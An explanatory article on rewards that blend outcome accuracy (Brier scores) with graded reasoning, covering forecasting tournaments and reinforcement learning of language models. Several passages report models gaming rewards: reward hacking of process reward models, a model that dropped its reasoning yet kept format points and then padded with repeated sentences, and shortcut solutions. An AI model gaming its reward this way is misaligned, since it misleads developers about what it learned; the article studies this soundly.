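# Rewards that combine graded reasoning with outcome accuracy

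## What a blended reward is

A blended reward is a single payment or score based on both how accurate an answer turned out to be and how good a judge found the reasoning behind it. Organisers of forecasting tournaments have offered such rewards to people. Developers of AI models use them in training, where the reward determines which behaviours a model learns.

The simplest case has one forecaster and one question. Suppose a tournament asks in March whether a central bank will cut interest rates by the end of June. The organisers decide beforehand that accuracy counts for four fifths of the reward and reasoning for one fifth. A forecaster answers 70% and attaches a written rationale covering the inflation figures and the bank's recent statements. A judge reads the rationale the same week and gives it 6 out of 10. In June the bank cuts rates, and the organisers convert the 70% into an accuracy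 score of 0.91 out of 1, using a formula given below. The forecaster receives 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.85. If the bank had left rates unchanged, the accuracy score would have been 0.51, the grade would still have been 0.6, and the reward would have been about 0.53.

In symbols:

R = wO + (1 − w)J

Here O is the outcome score, J is the reasoning grade and w is the weight on the outcome. Both O and J run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. At w = 1 the reward depends only on the outcome score, and at w = 0 it depends only on the reasoning grade. The judge who grades the reasoning may be a person, a panel or another AI model, and often works from a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria.

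A blended reward uses both outcomes and graded reasoning because each has weaknesses on its own, and because people who use forecasts want reasons as well as numbers. Outcomes are hard to dispute, but they arrive late and involve a good deal of luck, so a 70% forecast that misses may still have been sensible. A judge can grade a rationale the day it comes in, but can also misread it or be swayed by good prose. A minister who receives only the figure 12% cannot tell which facts it rests on or what news should change it. A tournament that pays only for accuracy gives forecasters little reason to explain themselves, because with dozens of questions open, they usually gain more by spending a spare hour on the next question than on writing up the last one. Organisers therefore ask for reasons outright or pay for them. The forecasting platform Metaculus requires every bot in its 2026 AI tournament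 to post a comment explaining its reasoning with each forecast. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament that asked specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong track records) to explain their probabilities, with incentives to share their best arguments over four months of discussion. Neither group changed the other's views much.

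### The Brier score, and what makes a score proper

The 0.91 in the example comes from the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of something that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower Brier scores are better, so the outcome score is O = 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 means complete certainty in the wrong answer, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

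The original version of the Brier score is also still in use under the same name. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds up the squared errors for every possible result. For a 70% forecast of rain on a day when it rains, that gives (0.7 − 1)² for rain plus (0.3 − 0)² for no rain, or 0.18. This two-option form runs from 0 to 2, and on a yes-or-no question it is always double the single-probability form. The two are easy to confuse, so it matters which one is reported. A score of 0.25 is equivalent to coin-flipping on the single-probability scale but fairly good on the two-option scale. With the two-option form, the matching outcome score is O = 1 − (Brier score)/2.

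Brier's example was a set of ten forecasts that scored 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who knew only that it would rain 30% of the time would have forecast a 30% chance every time and scored 0.42.

Brier worried that scoring systems encourage "hedging", in which forecasters report whatever the formula favours instead of what they believe. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define this by comparing expected scores. Let S(P, Q) be the score that a forecaster who believes Q expects from reporting P, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q.

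The Brier score passes, and for a single probability the algebra is short. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only at q = p. Someone who believes 70% expects a score (lower is better) of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 90% and 0.30 from claiming certainty. Another rule that looks just as reasonable gives a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between the forecast and the result. Under that rule, the same forecaster expects 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from claiming certainty, so the rule encourages exaggeration.

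Reversing the score's direction to get O keeps it proper. A proper score stays proper when you multiply it by a constant or add a constant to it, according to *Prediction scores*, a guide to the statistics package inlabru. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement possible, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

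Gneiting and Raftery note that adding a term that does not depend on the forecast keeps a proper score proper. So wO + (1 − w)J still rewards honesty at any w above zero if the judge's grade would be the same whatever probability the forecaster wrote down. This is no longer guaranteed if judges favor bold or cautious probabilities.

### How a reward trains a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that its parameters determine. Given a maths problem, a reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. In reinforcement learning, a program or a judge scores the model's responses over thousands of rounds, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

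*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes rewards given at the end of a response, at the end of each reasoning step and at every token. A reward given only at the end is sparse because it provides one number for a response that may run to thousands of tokens, with no indication of which tokens helped.

Many developers now use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) for this training. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes it, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares them with one another. From each response's reward it subtracts the group's average, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

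advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when negative. For example, a judge might grade the reasoning in four responses to one problem, where only response A has the right answer.

| Response | O | J | R at w = 0.5 | Advantage from O alone | Advantage from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +1.73 | +1.63 |
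| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.58 | 0.00 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.82 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.82 |

When the reward depends only on the outcome, training discourages B, C and D equally. With the blended reward, training neither encourages nor discourages B, because its answer is wrong but well argued. This is a good thing only if B's reasoning really was better and didn't just sound that way.

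Suppose instead that all four answers are wrong. With O alone, every reward is identical, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation for tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. With the blend, only the grades vary. If they are 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, about as large as in the table, although the judge graded the responses almost equally. The advantages are the same at any w below 1, because the factor (1 − w) multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation and cancels. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system in which, likewise, only the reasoning scores drive learning when every response in a group has the same outcome.

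The weight an organiser or developer assigns to a component can differ a good deal from its effective weight, which is its actual influence on rewards and depends on how much its scores vary. For example, a judge who gives everything 0.6 has no effect on the ranking, even at w = 0.1.

For a language model, the grade J often comes from a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution and not only its final answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built one for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They had people label each step of solutions to competition-style maths problems as positive, negative or neutral, collecting about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The model learned to predict the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's overall score is the product of those probabilities. Three steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.34, so one doubtful step is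 enough to make the overall score low.

Lightman and colleagues then used reward models to select the best of many solutions to each problem. On recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, the solutions selected by the process reward model were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. Part of the reason may be that final-answer checking counts a right answer as a success even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

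That experiment involved choosing among finished solutions, though, and the model that wrote them never trained on the scores. Training is a harsher test because the model can adapt to the grader. It may engage in reward hacking, raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. *VeriGate* (2026) attributes this problem to process reward models learning from imperfect labels, which leaves consistent flaws that a model in training can exploit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has reported mixed results. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO did better with step-by-step scores than with one score per response. A year later, DeepSeek refused to use learned reward models on reasoning tasks for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) because it had seen models hack them in large-scale training. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*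 (2025), similarly concludes that process reward models are often the better choice for selecting among solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

### Adding, gating and separate pots

The formula R = wO + (1 − w)J adds the two parts, so a higher score on one can make up for a lower score on the other. At w = 0.5, a wrong answer with a perfect grade gets the same reward as a right answer with a grade of zero. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a simple summed reward, used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of the main model. It gave equal weight to a correctness check and a format check. The format check tested whether the reasoning was between the required tags and did not assess its quality.

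A gate is a rule that counts one component only if the other meets a condition. The usual version adds a reasoning bonus only when the answer is correct, so response B in the table would get nothing for its reasoning score of 0.8. Multiplying the two components has a similar effect. *AdaGuard* (2026), which trains models to check text against safety policies, uses a judge to score each reasoning trace from 0 to 5. In the configuration it reports, that score scales the correctness reward rather than being a separate term.

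Rewards for human forecasters can also be gated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Many of the questions concerned events decades away, so accuracy about other participants' forecasts had to replace accuracy about the events themselves.

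Some designs use both addition and multiplication. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a planner, a model that writes reasoning for a second model to carry out. Half the reward is the second model's result. The other half is a reasoning grade multiplied by how much the reasoning improved that result, so well-written reasoning that doesn't help the second model earns nothing from the grade. The quality of the grader still mattered, since replacing a purpose-trained grader with a general-purpose model that followed the same rubric lowered average performance from 54.89% to 51.54%.

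The remaining option is to reward accuracy and reasoning separately. The Metaculus Cup divides its $5,000 prize fund into $3,500 for accurate forecasting and $1,500 for the ten best comments, with $300 for the top one. Metaculus staff choose the comments for qualities such as clear reasoning, useful information or a strong case against the community's forecast, and a comment can win even if it pointed toward the wrong outcome. No formula combines the two scores. The 70% share for accuracy works somewhat like a weight, but each forecaster can decide which prize is worth the effort.

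## What outcome scores measure and what they miss

An outcome score such as the Brier score identifies the forecasters whose probabilities come closest to the truth when there are many questions, but luck can easily reverse the ranking when there are only a few. However many questions there are, the score depends only on the forecasters' answers, so it can't distinguish sound reasoning from a bad method that gives the same answers.

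### Separating skill from luck

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. Forecaster A says 70% and forecaster B says 60%. If the event happens, A's Brier score is 0.09 and B's is 0.16, where lower is better. If it doesn't happen, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.36. B therefore gets the better score 30% of the time, despite being further from the true probability.

A's expected advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question, and its standard deviation is about 0.092, roughly nine times as large. Over n independent questions like this one, chance variation in the average advantage (its standard error) shrinks to 0.092/√n. The expected advantage reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, at about 340 questions.

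Shorter contests are unreliable. After ten questions, A leads only if at least seven events happen, so B is ahead 35% of the time, more often than after a single question. After 100 questions, B is still ahead about 12% of the time. In general, if the true probability is p and B is off by d, it takes 16p(1 − p)/d² questions to tell the two apart. If B had said 65%, it would take over 1,300.

Related questions provide less information than independent ones. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that many economic indicators follow the state of the global economy. Twenty questions about growth in twenty countries may provide little more information than one question about a global recession. A forecasting platform can at least keep adding questions, but a science funder may wait years for each result.

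Luck also affects training. If a 70% event doesn't happen, the best forecast judged by the outcome alone was 0%. Lee and colleagues therefore propose also training on prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. If a market price is always 5 percentage points off, it typically takes about 84 similar events for their average outcome to become as accurate as that price, since √(0.21/84) = 0.05. Lee and colleagues recommend using prices alongside outcomes because a model that learns only to match the market will struggle to beat it.

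### Right answers from bad reasoning

Asking more questions reduces the effect of luck but doesn't expose a bad method that keeps producing right answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, measured wrong answers and faulty reasoning separately on grade-school maths problems. Training on final answers alone and training on the reasoning steps led to similar rates of wrong answers, but the models needed feedback on the steps, or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback, to get the steps right. The study's best results reduced final-answer errors from the previous record of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%, an improvement that outcome scores don't measure.

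Current models rarely have trouble with problems that easy. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts on much harder problems. They counted a correct solution as a shortcut if it replaced the step the problem was meant to test with guessing, numerical search or something similar. For example, a model might guess a formula and check that it fits a few cases, without ruling out other formulas.

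The researchers collected 3,528 solutions to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A panel of three AI models judged whether each solution took a shortcut, without seeing the correct answer. The panel found shortcuts in 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. On a separate set of easy problems, the figure was 2.2%. Among answers that would ordinarily be marked correct, the share that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

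These rates are rough. PhD specialists labelled 300 of the solutions, and the panel agreed with them about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that the specialists identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms. But about a third of the solutions in that sample were shortcuts. If only a tenth had been, the same error rates would have produced more false alarms than misses.

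Some shortcuts are arguably sound reasoning. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to make it. A model estimated their size by taking the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied sequences of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypassed the intended number theory. But the answer is certain, since every number has only one prime factorisation. The method would therefore serve anyone who just needs the six primes, although it is a problem for measuring mathematical skill.

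A further experiment gives better evidence that shortcuts inflate scores. The researchers told three leading models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem they couldn't solve rigorously. With the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost right answers had come from shortcuts. All this evidence concerns how finished models answer questions and doesn't show that outcome rewards taught them to take shortcuts.

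### Training forecasting models on outcomes

The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting research programme, held one group of human forecasters accountable for accuracy alone. AI researchers have since trained language models in much the same way, and the models' forecasts have improved.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters. It read news headlines, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. The training questions included 10,000 from Polymarket, a prediction market, and 100,000 generated automatically. The model saw each question only once, because on a second pass it could memorize the outcome.

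*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model and 5,120 questions generated from news articles. Its reward, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, is also a proper score. Both studies measured calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a model states and how often the events occur. Lower is better for every number in the table.

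| Study | Test questions | Brier score before → after | Calibration error before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 500 generated from news | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |

Before training, the 32-billion-parameter model was barely better than answering 50% to every question. After training, it beat an untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions. In the 2025 study, the final forecasts scored 0.190, which beat OpenAI's o1 at 0.202 but not Polymarket's own prices at 0.151. Those forecasts combined seven runs of that study's model, so some of the gain may have come from averaging. Even with 1,265 questions, luck affected the score, and its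 95% confidence interval ran from 0.178 to 0.203. The lead over o1 was statistically significant only because both models answered the same questions, which removes much of the chance variation.

Those models forecast from evidence that other software had collected. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models searched the web themselves and forecast real events due to resolve the next day. Once the outcomes were known, the system calculated the rewards and updated the models. Over eight days, accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. Even with a one-day horizon, about 36% of the questions had no retrievable answer on time, and the system discarded them.

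*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also let the model search, but had it forecast each past event from several earlier dates using only the news available at the time. On 230 later events, training raised the accuracy of its most likely answer from 41.6% to 50.5%. Its Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2 for questions with several options, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771. Ye and colleagues swapped which model gathered the evidence and which one forecast from it, and found that training had improved both skills. So outcome rewards can improve at least part of the process behind a forecast without anyone grading that process.

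The choice of outcome score matters too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five proper scores as rewards for the same model. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, while training on the logarithmic score gave the best calibration. For open-ended questions, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that the Brier score alone gave a model little incentive to find the right answer when its confidence was low. Adding a reward for correctness improved accuracy, and the model then answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

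### What happened to the visible reasoning

Better forecasts did not always come with better reasoning. Part of the problem in the 2025 study was that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which discards the size of the differences between rewards. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90%, and half of a model's responses say 90% while the other half say 100%. The 100% forecasts score better by 0.01 if the event happens, and the 90% forecasts score better by 0.19 if it doesn't. Saying 90% scores better on average because the rare loss from saying 100% is much larger than the usual gain. After the division, however, the better forecasts get an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1 in both cases. Since the 100% forecasts score better nine times out of ten, training pushes the model towards certainty.

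With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the probability scale, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. In one response, the model wrote that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something". Removing the division reduced that share to 7.9%. Ye and colleagues show mathematically that the division can also make a model underconfident, or shift probability between options, depending on how much scores vary under each outcome.

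With the division removed, some of the reasoning still switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or broke into fragments. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues added a scorer that deducted reward for gibberish, out-of-place foreign text and missing explanations. The scorer could also add a bonus for explanation quality, so this version of the reward did not depend only on outcomes. With these checks and the larger set of questions, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme and gibberish was less common, though some broken text remained.

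In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read two research ideas and predict which would do better on a benchmark. The reward was 3 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, with up to a point more or less for using the required format. Partway through training, the model stopped writing any reasoning but kept earning the format points. The researchers then penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, and the model repeated three or four sentences before answering.

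The fix was to show the model a small set of explanations from published papers before reinforcement learning began. The model then wrote coherent reasoning when trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but with another variant, Dr. GRPO, its reasoning became shorter and often superficial. For example, it would prefer an idea for being "more recent" when neither description gave a date.

Accuracy did not reveal these differences. The model that began reinforcement learning without example explanations scored 72.73%, and both models given them scored 71.35%. On an independent set of 1,750 pairs of ideas, the model with superficial reasoning scored 67.49%, and the one with coherent reasoning scored 61.83%. A model trained to give only the answer scored highest on the main test, at 77.1%. Mule and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the same idea when they reversed the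 order, so random guessing would have scored about 25%.

### Rationalising the outcome

Outcome rewards can also encourage reasoning that is fluent but wrong. Suppose an event with a true probability of 70% doesn't happen. One response weighed the evidence carefully and said 70%, while another misread an article and said 20%. The careless response gets the better Brier score, 0.04 against 0.49, so training makes its reasoning more likely. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may learn to write reasoning that explains what happened instead of weighing what was knowable at the time.

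The survey cites no experiment showing this. With enough varied questions, the errors should partly cancel, because the careful response in this example scores better 70% of the time, and by a larger margin than when it scores worse. The danger is greater when similar events are rare or the model sees the same questions repeatedly, since it can then learn the outcomes themselves.

Lee and colleagues argue that a forecasting model can get more reward by moving its forecasts towards 0% or 100%, even when its evidence doesn't justify that confidence. They contrast this with maths and coding, where they say it is nearly impossible to get the right answer without sound reasoning. The shortcut study undermines that contrast, at least for hard maths problems. Under a proper score, unjustified confidence reduces reward on average, so the incentive they describe must come from chance, overfitting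 or a distortion such as GRPO's division. Changing the training method may therefore fix part of the problem without a judge.

Lee and colleagues propose adding a reasoning grade to the outcome reward. A language model could grade whether the reasoning was appropriate, or researchers could train a reward model on experts' choices between pairs of rationales. In the example above, a good judge would give the careful response a higher grade even though its forecast scored worse. They also suggest having the model forecast related questions, such as whether an election candidate will lead in the October polls. Scoring these forecasts would provide more evidence about the model's understanding while still relying on outcomes.

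There appears to be no published test of adding a reasoning grade to outcome rewards, though one may exist in such a busy field. A direct test would train the same forecasting model on the same questions with and without the grade, then compare forecasts on new questions. The explanation bonus in the 2025 Polymarket study comes close, but the researchers did not test its effect separately. Han and colleagues describe UniPat AI's Echo, a forecasting system trained on rubric grades of its process instead of outcome rewards.

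## How well grades for reasoning track accuracy

Grading reasoning can help a reward encourage accuracy only if well-graded reasoning tends to come with accurate answers. Forecasting tournaments can test this because they collect thousands of probabilities with written rationales, and each forecast can later be checked against what happened. The link between grades and accuracy is weak for single forecasts and much stronger for a forecaster's average over many questions. But most of the forecasters had nothing to gain from the grade, and the link may weaken once the grade affects their reward.

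The studies below report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in accuracy that the grade accounts for, so 0.2 corresponds to 4% and 0.5 to 25%.

### What accurate forecasters write

*What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether good forecasters use comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often a kind of event happens. Forecasters in one tournament predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which is a start towards estimating how often such launches happen.

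The researchers also used software to score integrative complexity, which is how far a writer recognises different perspectives and connects them, on a scale of 1 to 7. The software scored two narrower versions as well. Dialectical complexity means weighing conflicting considerations, often with words like "however", and elaborative complexity means adding reasons that support the same conclusion, as with "moreover".

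The working-paper version, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, reports correlations between forecasters' average scores and their accuracy. Among 485 people recruited online for a 2019 tournament, the correlation was 0.18 for comparison classes, 0.17 for integrative complexity and 0.20 for dialectical complexity. It was 0.11 for elaborative complexity, about the same as for word count (0.12). The correlations were higher in the Good Judgment Project's data from 2011 to 2015, at 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for both integrative and dialectical complexity. That sample had 1,948 forecaster-years, where a forecaster-year is one person's record in one year.

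The makeup of the sample may explain part of the difference. The Good Judgment data included superforecasters, people working in teams and people who had taken a training course. These groups were more accurate on average and wrote differently, so pooling them with other forecasters probably raises the correlations. Length also complicates the results, since longer rationales scored much higher on all of these measures. Even so, comparison classes, integrative complexity and dialectical complexity predicted accuracy significantly better than word count did in both datasets.

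Reading what forecasters wrote was also more informative than asking them how they had reasoned. In the project's fourth year, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. The ticks correlated with accuracy at 0.15, while the results of a simple program that looked for comparison classes in their writing correlated at 0.33.

### Sixty markers scored by a language model

Language models make it possible to check for many more features. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, defined sixty reasoning patterns called Explanation Quality Markers. For example, "Statistical Reasoning" means using past data or base rates, and "Simplification Bias" means oversimplifying a complex situation. They predicted in advance whether each marker would be associated with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither.

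The rationales again came from the Good Judgment Project, so this study overlaps with the earlier one. The researchers kept each forecaster's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 rationales with their forecasts. For about $400, OpenAI's GPT-4o read each one and scored every marker 0 for no evidence, 1 for some evidence or 2 for clear evidence.

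A statistical method called LASSO then combined the markers into one score, giving weight to those that helped predict accuracy and dropping many of the rest. The researchers fitted the formula on four fifths of the questions and scored the remaining fifth, then repeated this for each fifth, to avoid testing the formula on the data that produced it. They did the same with groups of forecasters when predicting people's overall accuracy.

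The marker score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, measured by how much better a forecast's Brier score was than that of the crowd (the median of the eleven preceding forecasts). Among forecasters who had written at least ten rationales in a season, it correlated at 0.51 with their average accuracy that season. Older text-analysis methods, including word counts and the comparison-class program, together reached 0.06 for single forecasts and 0.39 for forecasters' season averages.

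The correlation for single forecasts looks small partly because luck limits how high it can go. Suppose every question has a true probability of 70%, and the crowd says 60%. Half the forecasters copy the crowd and half say 70%. Even a perfect judge, who always graded the 70% forecasts higher, would produce a correlation of only about 0.08. Real forecasts differ by more, so higher correlations are possible. Averaging over many questions removes much of the luck, as it does for outcome scores.

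Of the 36 markers with a clear relationship to forecasters' accuracy, 34 were related in the direction the researchers expected. Rationales showing confirmation bias, gut feeling or extreme confidence tended to come with worse forecasts, while concrete, factual rationales that considered the time remaining tended to come with better ones.

The marker with the largest positive weight was "Forecast and Rationale Align", which checks whether the probability fits the text. For example, a 60% forecast doesn't fit a rationale that calls the event very unlikely. GPT-4o could check this because it saw both the rationale and the probability. The marker is useful for prediction but causes a problem in a blended reward, because a grade that depends on the probability can weaken the incentive to report it honestly. A forecaster who had written an overconfident rationale could score higher on this marker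 by making the probability overconfident too.

### Better at finding the worst than the best

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score. The lowest group's Brier scores were worse than the crowd's by 0.13 on average, and the third-lowest group's by only 0.04. Above that, accuracy improved only slightly, by 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. When they averaged scores for each forecaster, accuracy kept rising up to the top group, but the largest gain was again at the bottom.

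A judge of this kind is therefore better at catching poor reasoning than at ranking good reasoning. A tournament could use it to set a minimum standard, but a prize for the best rationale would do little to identify the most accurate forecast. GRPO could make the problem worse by magnifying tiny differences in grades that, among good responses, may have little to do with accuracy.

The study also compared the marker score with other information about 990 forecasters over successive seasons. It fitted the formula on one season and tested it on the next.

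| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy of single forecasts | Correlation with forecasters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Marker score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Making smaller updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Past accuracy was clearly the best predictor of who would forecast well. The marker score was slightly better at predicting the accuracy of individual forecasts, since it used the text written for each one. Participation may also partly explain the correlations in the last column, because that measure of accuracy scored skipped questions as average performance.

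Where a track record exists, the grade mainly supplements it. The grade is more useful for newcomers, or for questions that will take years to resolve, because it needs only a rationale.

### Human ratings and the pull of length

In the project's fourth season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales from 1 to 5 on how useful they were and how well they applied the project's training guidelines, which covered techniques such as using comparison classes and searching for information. Unlike GPT-4o, they did not see the probability. The comparison covers 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each.

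A second comparison used questions from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment on teams. The questions resolved in summer 2025, and participants rated how much each rationale helped them revise their own forecasts. The researchers applied the marker formula from the older tournament without refitting it.

| Data | What the score predicts | Marker score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, fourth season | Single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
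| Good Judgment Project, fourth season | Forecasters' averages | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Team experiment, 2025 | Single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Team experiment, 2025 | Forecasters' averages | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The human ratings did much worse than the markers on single forecasts in the first dataset and slightly better in the second. The markers did better on forecasters' averages in both, although the difference in the first dataset was not statistically significant with only 141 forecasters. GPT-4o's training data might have included the outcomes of the first dataset's events, which took place from 2011 to 2015. This is less of a concern for the second dataset, because the training data ended in 2023, well before the 2025 questions resolved.

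Human raters were most distinctive in their preference for length. In the Good Judgment data, their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, which had almost no relationship with the accuracy of single forecasts (−0.03). Length was also the strongest single predictor of ratings in the 2025 data, at 0.53. If ratings like these determined a reward, writers could increase it by padding.

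The raters mostly favoured the features that went with accuracy, rating factual, concrete rationales higher and those based on gut feeling lower. However, they misjudged how much weight to give each feature. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast once the other features were taken into account, but it had almost no effect on the ratings.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human raters, because the marker formula's feature weights were fitted to three seasons of outcomes, while the raters' scores were used unadjusted. Some of the markers' advantage may therefore come from the fitting and not from GPT-4o reading more perceptively. The study did not test a grade out of ten requested directly from a language model, which would lack that fitting.

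### How far raters agree

If two judges would grade the same rationale very differently, either grade alone is a poor guide to anything, including accuracy. US intelligence agencies have a similar problem. They adopted common standards for written analysis after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out the current version, which includes nine "tradecraft" standards, such as explaining uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing logically.

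Evaluators grade a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each standard, according to National Intelligence University (2024). *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes a procedure in which two raters agree on a grade and a third checks it.

Researchers tested how consistently people can apply these standards by having fifteen raters in Melbourne each independently grade all 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. The raters had postgraduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays. Before grading, they spent two hours practising with the official scale and discussing their disagreements.

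The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their grades are unrelated. It was 0.37 for a single rater, which is poor by the usual conventions. Averaging the grades of three raters raised it to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90. Dropping the standard on visual information, which the raters applied very inconsistently, raised the three-rater figure to 0.76. Real reports may be harder to grade, because these problems contained all the information needed to solve them.

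Averaging helps because different raters' random errors partly cancel. If single grades have reliability r, the average of k grades has a reliability of about

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.37, this gives 0.64 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to the experimental results. The same problem arises with reviewers of grant proposals.

In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman compared raters with and without basic training. Training improved agreement among the raters and brought their grades closer to those of experts who had helped develop the problems. The results also depended on how the researchers combined the grades for separate standards into a total.

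None of this shows that reports with higher grades are more accurate. One of the nine standards is "makes accurate judgments", but raters in the Melbourne experiment graded it by how clearly a report stated a definite judgment, because they did not check predictions against later events. Marcoci and colleagues list the idea that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments as an assumption behind the standards and leave it for future research.

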